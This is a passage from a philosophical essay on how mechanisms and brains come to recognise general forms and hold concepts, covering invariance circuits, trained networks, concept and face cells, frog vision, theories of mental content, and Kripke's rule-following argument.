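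They offered this as a guess for anatomists to test, and remarked that even a mistaken circuit would show what kinds of circuit could recognise universals. One workable design is enough to show that a mechanism can respond to a general form, even if no brain uses it. But an explanation of how people recognise triangles depends on which design the brain actually uses.

Pitts and McCulloch also described a mechanism that changes the input until it reaches a standard form, using eye movement as their example. They proposed that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, computes the centre of brightness of the visual scene and turns the eyes until they point at it. A square that appears anywhere in the field is therefore brought to the middle, and later stages only have to deal with squares there. The remaining distance acts as an error signal, which shrinks as the eyes turn, and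 the eyes stop when it reaches zero.

They had some evidence for this from Julia Apter's experiments on cats. She had applied strychnine, which makes nerve cells more excitable, to single points on the colliculus and then flashed a diffuse light. For each treated spot, the cats' eyes turned towards a particular point in the visual field, which nearly matched the place on the retina that sends signals to that spot. This is consistent with a map in the colliculus that guides the gaze, but it does not show that the colliculus computes a centre of brightness.

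For the method to work in general, the mechanism must be able to compute unambiguously from the input how far the input is from the standard form. Suppose the ring turns each pattern until cell 0 is active and cell 5 is inactive. Any pair of neighbours then ends up on cells 0 and 1. But a pair with one inactive cell between them can stop on either cells 0 and 2 or cells 0 and 4, and a later stage might treat these as different figures.

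In both of these designs, an internal state can carry information about a figure without looking like it. Pitts and McCulloch wrote that the output of such circuits would rarely resemble what it stands for "any closer than a man's name does his face". They imagined a sheet of cells that responds only to corners and adds up its activity while the mechanism enlarges and shrinks the image. The corners of a square would trace four lines out from the centre, so the summed activity for a square of any size would be a four-spoked star.

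This greatly weakens the argument about images. Berkeley was right that a picture of a triangle has to show some particular triangle. But an internal state that isn't a picture doesn't need a triangle's angles. It can be a star or a single number that is the same for every triangle, so a visitor looking for something triangular in Leibniz's mill could miss it.

### Forms that no one can specify in advance

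Pitts and McCulloch had to choose the transformations before their mechanism could work. This is easy for position and pitch, because the possible shifts are known from geometry or the keyboard. It can be harder for shape. Stretching and slanting can turn a triangle into any other triangle. They can also turn a square into any parallelogram, but not into a kite or most other four-sided figures, so they suit "triangle" but not "four-sided figure".

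Most everyday concepts are much harder to define by transformations. An armchair, a bar stool and a beanbag are all seats, but people disagree about whether each is a chair. Any list of shifts, stretches and rotations that could change a kitchen chair into every other chair would also change it into things that are not chairs. *Prey* is even harder, because a fly is prey for a frog but not for a cow. The fly may look the same to both animals, so no transformation of the image could separate the two cases.

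A group does exist for chairs. It consists of every rearrangement of the set of all possible images that takes images of chairs to images of chairs. But an engineer can't use this group to build a mechanism that recognizes chairs, because specifying the group requires already knowing which images show chairs.

### Learning what to ignore

Trained networks avoid the need for a list, because they learn from examples that come with the right answers.

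The ring can show this too. Suppose it has six detectors, one for each pair of neighbouring cells, and each detector is 1 if both of its cells are active and 0 otherwise. An output unit takes the weighted sum of their values. Each weight starts at 0.2, the correct output for a pair of neighbours is 1, and each example moves the active detector's weight halfway from its present value to 1. If a pair on cells 2 and 3 appears three times, the weight of its detector goes to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. After enough examples at every position, all six weights are close to 1, and the unit gives nearly the same output wherever the pair lies, although nobody programmed it to ignore position.

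But if no example ever has cells 5 and 0 active, the weight of that detector stays at 0.2, and the trained unit responds weakly to that pair when it should respond as it does to the others. The averaging mechanism avoids this error because its designer built in every rotation. A network can learn to ignore position, size or lighting only as far as its examples and structure allow.

Many networks for recognising images combine the two methods. In a *convolutional* network, a layer applies the same small detector at every place in the image. *Pooling* then combines the results from neighbouring places, for instance by keeping only the largest, so that a small shift of the image makes little difference. This is close to what Pitts and McCulloch proposed. The designer again chooses the shifts in advance, but training determines what the detectors respond to. Further layers repeat these steps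 on the results, so early layers may respond to edges and later ones to corners, wheels or faces.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner connected this design with the empiricists in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), whose title alludes to Hume's magical faculty. In what he calls *transformational abstraction*, each layer converts the input so that differences that matter for the classification count for more and those that don't, which engineers call nuisance variation, count for less.

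If the active cells on the ring change from 0 and 1 to 3 and 4, four cells change state, whereas a change from 0 and 1 to 0 and 2 affects only two. A cell-by-cell comparison would therefore group the neighbours 0 and 1 with the separated pair 0 and 2, rather than with the neighbours 3 and 4. When a later unit adds up the outputs of the six detectors, it gives 1 for both pairs of neighbours and 0 for the separated pair, so the neighbouring pairs are now grouped together. In a deep network, this regrouping happens gradually over many layers, and for many kinds of difference at once.

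On Buckner's reading, Locke, Berkeley and Hume were each partly right. Locke was right that a mind can have one representation that covers all triangles. In a neural network, this representation is a region in the space of possible activations of a late layer, and the activations for triangles of every shape fall within it. Berkeley and Hume were right that general thought draws on particular cases, because a suitable network can also start from a point in that region and produce an image of a particular triangle.

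This account improves on Hume's because it replaces the habit he left unexplained with steps that someone can write down and test. It also gives resemblance a definite meaning. Two inputs resemble each other at a given layer if they produce similar activations there, and training determines which inputs do.

A trained network may not rely on the same resemblances as people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2019 with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the surface, they named the shape about 96 per cent of the time. A standard convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs classified the pictures by shape only 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on copies of the photographs with the surface textures replaced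 by the styles of paintings, the figure rose to 81 per cent.

Both networks had learned to respond alike to many different cats, but they ignored different things because they had learned from different examples. So correct answers on ordinary photographs don't show whether a network has grouped cats by their outline, by their fur or by something that no one has thought to vary.

### Cells that respond to one person

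Some cells in the human brain respond similarly to things that look far less alike than two photographs of cats. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in eight patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures began. The researchers first showed each patient about 90 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had made at least one cell respond.

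The researchers recorded 993 units, each either a single cell or a few neighbouring cells whose signals the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded across different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry and to a drawing of her. It responded to pictures of her in the lead role of the film *Catwoman* and to the letters of her name, as a UCLA news release, *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), also reported. It did not respond to pictures of other women dressed as Catwoman.

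Shifting, stretching or rotating a photograph of a face cannot turn it into a written name, so a fixed set of geometrical transformations cannot explain why the cell responds to both. The patient must at some time have learned that the name belongs to the woman, and this learned association can explain the response. The cell's activity resembles neither the face nor the name, as Pitts and McCulloch expected of such states.

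Researchers now call such neurons *concept cells*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe them as responding selectively and invariantly to meaningful things such as particular people, places or objects. But a test with 90 pictures can't show that a cell responds to nothing else among the thousands of people and things a patient knows. A few electrodes are also very unlikely to have landed on the only cell that responds to Halle Berry. Probably many cells do, and each also responds to things that nobody showed the patient.

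Another unit described in the news release responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and to the letters "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". It also responded to pictures of a Baha'i temple. The same pattern of firing is consistent with several explanations. If the patient mistook the temple for the opera house, the response fits the patient's judgement. If the patient could tell them apart, the unit may group buildings that look similar, or landmarks that the patient associates with one another.

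### Whether context changes the response

A cell that responds to a person's photographs and name might still respond differently in different situations. In rodents and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus commonly change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of people. They recorded 737 units from the hippocampus and the amygdala, a neighbouring structure, in nine patients with epilepsy. Each patient learned four short stories, usually two about each of two familiar people. In one story, the narrator met the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls around Christmas. Patients then saw a picture from the start of a story and had to retell the rest.

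While patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of these units responded differently to the two stories about the same person. The researchers could analyse 22 of the units during retelling, and none differed between stories. A computer program that used the activity of all the recorded units correctly identified the person or place in a story 84 per cent of the time during learning. It picked the correct one of the two stories 46 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

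The researchers had used the same photograph of a person in both stories, which could by itself explain why the responses matched during learning. The retelling is better evidence because the patients no longer saw the photograph. Firing rose before they spoke the person's name, so the cells were not just responding to its sound.

A larger experiment found more influence from context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, which served as the context, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", followed by two pictures for the patient to compare. Of 597 neurons whose firing depended on which picture was showing, 73 also fired differently depending on the question. One of these responded only to a hamburger, and more strongly when the question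 was which item the patient had last seen in real life. Only 50 of all the neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. Another 127 varied with the question but showed no general preference for any picture.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Of the neurons that distinguished between pictures, 88 per cent showed no general effect of the question. If the true share affected by context were 12 per cent in both experiments, a sample of 33 would contain at most one such cell about 8 per cent of the time, which is somewhat unlikely but not extraordinary. The experiments also varied different things, since a question changes what a patient has to do with a picture, while a story only changes what else happened. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reported that neurons in this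 region can change what they represent between a spatial task and a memory task, which also suggests that the task matters.

Many of these cells seem to respond to the same person or thing across different situations, while a minority do not. Bausch's team proposed that remembering a thing in a context depends on separate sets of cells firing together, one for the thing and one for the context. The University of Bonn (2026) said a next step is to find out whether disrupting the interaction between these cells stops people from retrieving the right memory.

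The experiment with questions provides less evidence about the kind of generality Locke had in mind, because each session used only four pictures. A cell that responded to a picture of a biscuit whichever of the five questions was asked might or might not have responded to a different biscuit.

### Having a concept

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* concludes from these responses that a concept cell "represents a semantic concept". The recordings support only the weaker claim that a cell can respond similarly to things that look nothing alike. The examples of the ring and of trained networks show how a mechanism can come to do this, so an idealist is wrong to claim that only a mind outside nature could bring many different cases under one response.

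Green's distinction between similar feelings and an idea of their similarity still applies. The ring responds alike to every pair of neighbours but, like the triangle device, can't judge or infer anything from that, whereas the patients could. Someone who knows who Halle Berry is can say that she is an actress, wonder whether she is in Los Angeles, or decide that the woman across the street only looks like her. The unit's response may help with all of these, but a cell with the same responses could also be part of a system that did nothing further with its signals. Such a system would sort pictures of her from pictures of other people without being able to think that the woman in the picture is an actress.

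## What makes a response count as the use of a particular concept

Scientists usually name a nerve cell after whatever makes it fire most, which is how a cell in a patient's brain became known as the Halle Berry neuron. A cell's firing usually coincides with several things, though such a name suggests that the firing stands for only one. In a frog's pond, most small, dark, moving things are insects, and most of those insects are food. A cell in the frog that fires when an insect passes could stand for a fly, for food or for a small, dark, moving thing.

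### The frog's "bug perceivers"

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded signals from single fibres in the optic nerve of leopard frogs (*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, 1959). Two of the colleagues, Pitts and McCulloch, had designed the averaging mechanism twelve years earlier. They chose frogs partly because a frog's eye has relatively simple connections to its brain and hardly moves except to keep the image steady. A frog chooses its food only by size and movement. It will starve among insects that don't move, and it will leap at any moving object of about the right size, including a dangled bit of meat.

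Earlier physiologists had tested frogs' eyes with spots of light. Lettvin's team wanted to use things that a frog would eat or flee from, as well as geometrical figures. They put a 14-inch aluminium bowl in front of the eye and moved small objects around the inside with a magnet held behind the bowl.

Most fibres fell into four groups. One group responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The team called the fourth group *convexity detectors*. Each fires when a small dark object, up to about 3 degrees wide (six times the width of the full moon), enters its part of the visual field, and keeps firing if the object stops there. It doesn't respond to a straight edge, so a large dark square produced a good response when it entered corner first but none when it entered side first.

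The team also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and these fibres did not respond. When they put a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, the response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, there was no response. Changes in the lighting made little difference.

Lettvin and colleagues' rule was to name a fibre after the quality that excites it most. That rule supports calling these fibres detectors of a "small dark thing that moves against its background" at least as well as detectors of a "bug", since the fibre also fired for the fly-sized object on the photograph, which was not a bug. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?"

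Philosophers became interested in the frog because it also snaps at lead pellets. The same cells do the same things whether their firing stands for food or for a small dark moving thing. If it stands for food, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it stands for a small dark moving thing, the frog was right about what was there, even though the pellet wasn't food.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use the standard terms *vehicle* for the physical state that does the representing, here the firing, and *content* for what it represents. A theory of content explains what gives a vehicle its content, for instance why a state represents cats and not cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues also ask what gives states of artificial networks their content.

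### Correlation

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that content comes from information of the kind tree rings carry about a tree's age. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F, given the signal, is 1.

Suppose that flies cause 95 of every 100 firings of the frog's fibre and drifting seeds cause the other 5. Given a firing, the probability of a fly is 0.95 and the probability of a small dark moving thing is 1. If carrying information requires a probability of 1, the firing carries the information that a small dark moving thing is there, but not that a fly is. The frog can then never be wrong, however, because anything that makes the fibre fire helps to determine what the firing stands for. If we lower the required probability to 0.9, "fly" qualifies, but so do "insect"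 and "small dark moving thing", and we have no basis for choosing between them.

Dretske's solution was to separate a period of learning from later use. While a child is learning a concept, a teacher corrects the child until the right things, and only those, produce the response. This training fixes the concept's content, so if something else triggers the response later, the child has made a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the later cause would usually have triggered the response during training too, had it been present. If so, it is hard to see why the response should count as an error once training has ended.

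The solution doesn't help with frogs, since Lettvin's team thought the frog's way of processing images was genetically built in. Dretske later gave function a larger role. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that learning can give the state that function by putting it in control of a movement *because* of what it indicates.

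### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor thought that mistaken uses of a concept depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. On a dark night, someone may see a horse and think "cow". If cows didn't cause that thought, horses wouldn't either, since the person thinks "cow" only because the horse looks like one. But if the person learned to tell the two apart in the dark, horses would stop causing the thought and cows would still cause it. So the thought is about cows. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence* and developed the idea in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990).

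The test gives a different result for the frog. If the fibres lost their response to small dark moving things, neither flies nor pellets would make them fire. No known change in the fibres would remove the response to pellets but leave the response to flies. Both depend on the response to small dark moving things, so on this theory the firing stands for small dark moving things. Fodor accepted this and concluded that a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake.

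But the argument may go further. Flies and pellets make the fibre fire only by casting a small dark patch that moves across the retina. If the fibre didn't respond to such patches, it wouldn't respond to objects, but it would still fire if a laser drew the same patch on the retina with no object there. By the same test, the firing would stand for a patch on the retina rather than anything in the pond.

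Fodor's solution was that people can come to think of a cow in many ways, such as seeing one, hearing mooing or reading the word, and that these share no pattern of sensory stimulation. The unit that responded to both Halle Berry's photograph and her written name shows the same variety on a small scale. This variety makes Fodor's theory more plausible for human concepts than for a frog's fibre, which can be activated in essentially one way.

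The theory also leaves the dependence unexplained. Horses cause the thought only because cows do, and the obvious reason is that the person means *cow* by it and mistakes the horse for one. Someone trying to explain meaning can't use that reason. Fodor replied that the dependence is enough for content however it comes about, which is consistent but explains little about how a mechanism gets a concept.

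### Biological function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories on which content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. "Function" here has the sense biologists use when they say that the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the usual definition, that a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection recently favoured traits of that type. Salivary glands, for example, have the function of secreting saliva because secreting it benefited the animals that had them.

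A blocked gland still has the function of secreting, although it secretes nothing. In the same way, a state may have the function of occurring when food is near but still occur when there is only a pellet. The theory therefore allows for mistakes, which Dretske's definition of information did not.

The function theorists disagree about which mistakes the frog makes. In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that *use* the firing, which control the frog's snap and digest the catch. In past generations, these systems' response to the firing helped frogs survive only when they caught food. Millikan concludes that the firing stands for frog food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

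Karen Neander looked at the cells that *produce* the firing. Whether a fly is nutritious makes no difference to the light that reaches the frog's eye, so in her view the cells can't have the function of responding to nutrition. Their function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. When a healthy frog's cells fire at a pellet, they have detected such a thing, and the frog's visual system has worked perfectly. But if brain damage made a frog's cells fire at a slow, edible snail, Millikan's account would seem to count the firing as correct, even though the frog's vision had gone wrong.

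Neander later discussed toads, whose prey-catching the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert had studied in detail. A toad will snap at a short bar that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but mostly ignores the same bar when it moves sideways. Certain cells in its midbrain also respond more strongly to the lengthwise motion. On Neander's account, these cells represent a worm-like shape and motion, and on Millikan's they represent prey.

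Evolutionary history alone does not decide whether the content is *food* or *small dark thing*, because both properties helped the frog's ancestors survive. Catching small dark things would not have helped them if those things had not been food, and their cells would not have fired for food that was large and pale. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories. Which answer looks better depends on what one wants content to explain. Millikan's answer, *food*, explains why snapping was useful, and Neander's, *small dark thing*, explains how the frog finds things to snap at. One could accept both contents, in which case a frog that snaps at a pellet is right about its size and wrong about its value as food. None of these answers is *fly*, since beetles would have served the frog just as well.

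The theories also make content depend on the past. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact physical duplicate of a man. Natural selection did not shape this Swampman and he has learned nothing, so on these theories his states have no content, at least at first. Yet he walks and talks like anyone else, and it seems he must be thinking about something. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains how critics use the example against Millikan, Neander, Dretske and David Papineau.

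A defender can answer that intuitions about such bizarre cases are a poor guide. A stone that happens to fit a lock does not have the function of opening it. A swamp frog is more of a problem, because it would catch flies exactly as an ordinary frog does, and a diagram of its nerve cells would explain the catch equally well. History explains why ordinary frogs have those cells and what it means for the cells to fail, but a biologist who wants to know how a frog caught this fly doesn't need that history.

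### What face cells respond to

Biologists rarely know much about how selection shaped the cells in a monkey's brain, so they name them mostly by what makes them fire. *Face cells*, which respond more to faces than to other things, lie in the inferotemporal cortex, an area towards the lower side of the brain that handles late stages of object vision. In 2023 Kasper Vinken and colleagues reported that a face cell's responses to other objects predict how strongly it prefers faces.

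Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, extended this to objects in which people see a face, such as a slice of toast. They recorded from 371 sites in eight macaques, and each recording picked up activity from several neighbouring cells. The monkeys saw 100 pictures of objects with an illusory face and 100 of the same kinds of object without one. Sites that responded more strongly to real faces tended to respond more strongly to the illusory ones too.

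The researchers then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them. When people rated how easily they could see a face, from 0 to 10, a set of the original pictures averaged 7.2 and the shuffled ones averaged 1.8. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the difference between illusory faces and ordinary objects fell to 15 per cent of its original size. The corresponding difference in the face cells' responses fell much less, to 37 per cent in one region and 57 per cent in another. The quarters that contained the "eyes", in which a person might see only a round hole in a belt, accounted for about three quarters of the cells' preference when shown on their own.

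To test whether responses to ordinary objects could predict this preference, the team used an artificial network trained to classify objects. For each site, they found the weighted combination of the network's features that best matched the site's responses to pictures with no real or illusory faces. They then used the same combination to predict the site's responses to the illusory faces. The predicted and actual preferences correlated at 0.71 in one region and 0.76 in the other, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The predictions also correlated with the sites' preference for real faces, at 0.68 and 0.56. The network's training pictures included some faces, which may have influenced its features.

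These results suggest that "face cells" respond to features that many objects have to some degree and faces have in abundance, so the label seems to describe only what the cells respond to most strongly. The Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* uses an imaginary "tennis neuron" to describe how a cell for a real category would behave. It would fire for a racket and a ball, which look nothing alike, but not for a lemon, which looks rather like the ball.

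More recent work partly restores the name. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three macaques more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each picture by 60 numbers, f₁ to f₆₀, taken from an artificial network, and modelled a cell's response as

r = c₁f₁ + … + c₆₀f₆₀.

The weights c₁ to c₆₀ give the cell's *preferred axis*, the direction of change in a picture that raises the cell's response fastest. If the cell treats faces like any other object, pictures of faces and pictures of objects should give the same axis. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two axes were similar, and both pointed towards faces. Then, within about 20 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed. In one region, 62 per cent of the cells clearly reversed their preference along the main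 dimensions, and cells became sensitive to finer differences between individual faces. The axis for other objects stayed the same.

The studies are easier to reconcile than they look. A cell's early reactions to objects can show that it prefers faces, but not which faces it will prefer a moment later. An average over the whole response mixes the two stages. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay says researchers should give up the strict idea that a cell has one fixed response to particular stimuli. A label such as "face" would then have to apply to a cell at a particular time.

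Even so, the recordings don't settle what the cells represent, just as the frog example didn't settle what the frog's cells represent. Steam from a shower can set off a smoke alarm, because the alarm responds to particles in the air, but its function is still to detect smoke. A cell that responds to eye-like spots might likewise have the function of detecting faces. Neander's approach would favour saying that the cell represents the spots, while Millikan's would favour saying that it represents faces. People's ability to tell a face from a belt doesn't settle which is right for a monkey's cells, either, since the researchers did not have the monkeys report what they saw.

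### Concepts as places among reasons

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who drew on Kant, would have denied that a cell's firing amounted to an awareness of something *as* a face, even if the cell fired for every face and for nothing else. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he wrote that when we describe a state as one of knowing, we place it in "the logical space of reasons". We are saying that the person can justify a claim and is answerable for it, which is more than saying what caused the state. He even called all awareness of kinds and resemblances "a linguistic affair".

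Sellars describes a young man who sells neckties. After electric light is installed in his shop, he holds up a tie and says that it is green. A customer takes it outside, where both can see that it is blue. The man learns to say that the tie *looks* green indoors, and eventually to infer that it is blue. To do this, he has to know which conditions are good for judging colours and what to conclude when they are bad. Sellars holds that this knowledge is part of having the concept *green*, so nobody could acquire the concept first and the knowledge later.

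This seems to make concepts impossible to learn, because a child would need many of them before having any. Sellars answered that adults first train a child to make the right noises in front of the right things, and that the noises become judgements only as the child learns how one bears on another. He could therefore explain how learning gets started by appealing only to other speakers, whereas Green had appealed to an eternal consciousness.

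In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom, a later American philosopher influenced by Sellars, argues that a response gets its conceptual content from its place in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. He gives the example of a parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't know that anything follows from what it says. A person who calls a thing red is committed to its being coloured and to its not being green all over, and can give the claim as a reason for stopping at a traffic light. Brandom notes that iron responds reliably to damp air by rusting, yet nobody says that it classifies the air as damp.

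On this view, it is a mistake to choose between *fly*, *food* and *small dark thing* as the frog's concept, because the firing of its neurons makes it snap but doesn't lead it to any conclusion. To have the concept *food*, the frog would need to draw different conclusions from "this is food" and "this is small and dark". For instance, after biting on a pellet, it would have to give up "this is food" but keep "this is small and dark". This is a good test because the two concepts apply to the same things in the pond and differ only in what follows from them.

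Identifying concepts by the inferences people draw has its own difficulty. Someone who believes that whales are fish draws different conclusions from "that is a whale" than a biologist does. If every inference counts towards the concept, the two do not share the concept *whale* and so can't disagree about whales. If only some inferences count, we need a way to decide which. Brandom's answer relies on what speakers are *entitled* to infer, rather than what they happen to infer, and so depends on there being correct and incorrect ways to use a word.

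### Perception without concepts

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that perception can represent the world without any of this. *A Real Science of Mind* (Burge 2010) begins with a weak sense of "represent", in which a plant's state represents the direction of light simply because it functions to correlate with it. Perception also requires states that can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge finds evidence for such states in *perceptual constancies*, which are capacities to see the same property of a thing under very different kinds of stimulation. A person or a bird can see a stone as the same size from 6 inches and from 60 yards, although its image is much smaller at 60 yards. A bee can see a surface as yellow in white or red light.

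Burge describes how a visual system could work out distance from the angles of the eyes. Suppose the eyes are 6 centimetres apart and an object lies straight ahead, so that each eye turns inwards by the same angle θ. The object's distance d is then 3 centimetres divided by tan θ. An angle of about 1.7 degrees gives a distance of 1 metre, and an angle of about 3.4 degrees gives half a metre. The system can then estimate the object's size from its distance and the size of its image. The perceiver doesn't need to know any geometry or give a reason for the estimate.

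Green argued that the object a person sees is not the stimulus, and concluded that it lies within consciousness. A system with constancies also goes beyond the stimulus, since it gives the same estimate of a stone's size for many different images. But bees have constancies, and hardly anyone would place a bee in the space of reasons. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that philosophers from Kant's successors onwards have demanded too much of perceivers.

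Burge also doubts that biological function can explain accuracy. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow may be wrong nine times out of ten and still live longer than one that bolts more selectively. Its alarm fulfils its function by being useful, even though it is mostly inaccurate. Millikan can reply that bolting helped the rabbit's ancestors only when there was a fox, so the alarm's function still depends on foxes. This seems right about the alarm, but it would not explain why the rabbit sees the shadow as having a certain size and distance.

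A reductionist may ask how far constancies go beyond the invariance of a trained network. An autofocus camera can measure its distance from a person, yet few would say that it sees. Burge's example shows that a perceptual system can represent a stone's size without using reasons, but it is less clear that constancy alone makes a mechanism a perceiver.

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, uses experiments on infants to distinguish seeing from thinking. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he takes concepts to be representations used in thought, reasoning and deciding. He argues that infants of about six to eleven months perceive colours in categories but don't yet have colour concepts.

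Alice Skelton and colleagues found evidence for the first half of this claim in 2017. They showed infants aged four to six months one colour until it was familiar, then showed it beside another. The infants' attention to the new colour suggested that they grouped hues into something like red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Infants that young can't have learned the categories from colour words.

For the second half, Block can point to experiments in which infants see a colour but don't use it. In a 1999 study by Teresa Wilcox, a green ball went behind a screen and a red ball came out the other side. The screen was too narrow to hide two balls, so an infant who concluded from the colours that there were two should find the scene odd and look at it for longer. Infants looked longer at eleven and a half months but not earlier. When the objects differed in shape, they did so at four and a half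 months. The younger infants could evidently solve this kind of problem, but did not use colour to solve it.

Failing to use colour in one task doesn't prove that an infant lacks colour concepts. Wilcox and Catherine Chapa later found that infants of nine and a half months used colour if they had first watched containers of one colour pound a nail and those of another colour scoop and pour salt. The infants may have had the concept all along and ignored colour because a ball's colour rarely matters to what it does, or the demonstration may have helped them start to form the concept. Block's interpretation is reasonable for infants who have had no such help, but the evidence doesn't rule out that they have a concept they rarely use.

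Sellars could accept all these results and say that the infants only respond differently to different colours. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "awareness". But if a concept must be usable in judging and inferring, the evidence from bees and infants makes it hard to maintain that all perception requires concepts. This evidence does not show that someone can see a thing *as food*, and wonder whether it is food, without having the concept *food*.

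### What lies outside the perceiver

Suppose a biologist had a complete mechanistic description of one frog and nothing else. On Dretske's early theory, the biologist would also need to know what is in the pond and how often each thing makes the fibres fire in order to say what the firing stands for. Fodor's theory requires facts about what would make the fibres fire in other circumstances. The biologist could work out many of those facts from the frog's parts and the laws of optics. Millikan's and Neander's theories also require the history of the frog's ancestors. Millikan and Neander disagree about what the firing stands for even when they agree on that history, so the biologist would also have to decide which part of it matters.

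All of these are ordinary facts about the natural world, so none of them supports idealism. But they mean that a description of the frog alone can leave out facts, since two frogs with identical parts could differ in what their states stand for. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, an ordinary frog and its duplicate from the swamp do differ in this way.

Burge also thinks content depends on a perceiver's relations to its surroundings, but he puts more emphasis on explanation. He argues that standard accounts of neural patterns can't explain vision because they don't relate those patterns to the environment that a perceiver perceives accurately or inaccurately. A complete mechanistic description would already include most of the difference Block draws between perceiving a colour and having a concept of it. That difference depends on whether colour signals reach the systems an infant reasons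 with, and anyone who could identify those systems could trace the connections.

What the inferential view would add to a list of everything a person does and would do depends on what counts as inference. If having the concept *red* means being disposed to infer "coloured" from "red", and not to infer "green", the list is enough to settle whether someone has it, because it covers what that person would conclude. Brandom requires more than dispositions. He thinks the person must be *right* to conclude that a red thing is coloured, and he explains this correctness by appeal to a community whose members hold one another to account. If the community's standards are just further dispositions, a longer list covering everyone would include them. If they are not, even that list might leave out which inferences are correct. The same doubt arises for any rule that a person or a machine is supposed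 to follow.

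## Whether the mechanism settles which rule a system follows

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that no fact about a person settles which rule that person is following. He drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and described it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). The argument threatens the reductive position more than the frog example does, because facts about ponds and ancestors could supply what a description of a frog leaves out, while Kripke's sceptic claims that no fact of any kind could settle which rule a person follows.

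### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, explains that quus gives the ordinary sum for numbers less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If Jones meant quus, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past use of the word.

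Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild", but every sum Jones has done fits both functions. She might say she learned a general rule, such as pushing two heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count", since her past counting also fits a rule that departs from ordinary counting for heaps larger than any she has counted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows Jones perfect access to all the facts about her mind and behaviour. The sceptic claims that none of those facts makes it true that she meant plus, not that we can't find out what she meant.

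### Dispositions and machines

An obvious reply is that Jones would have answered 125 if someone had asked her last year. A mechanistic description of her brain would include this disposition, which seems to show that she meant plus. Kripke had three objections to this reply.

One problem is that nobody can add every pair of numbers. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sums. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, although it would decay long before it got there, so Jones's dispositions might likewise extend to huge numbers. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add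 the huge numbers, and we would learn little about Jones from what someone with such a brain would say.

People also make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he means a function without carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

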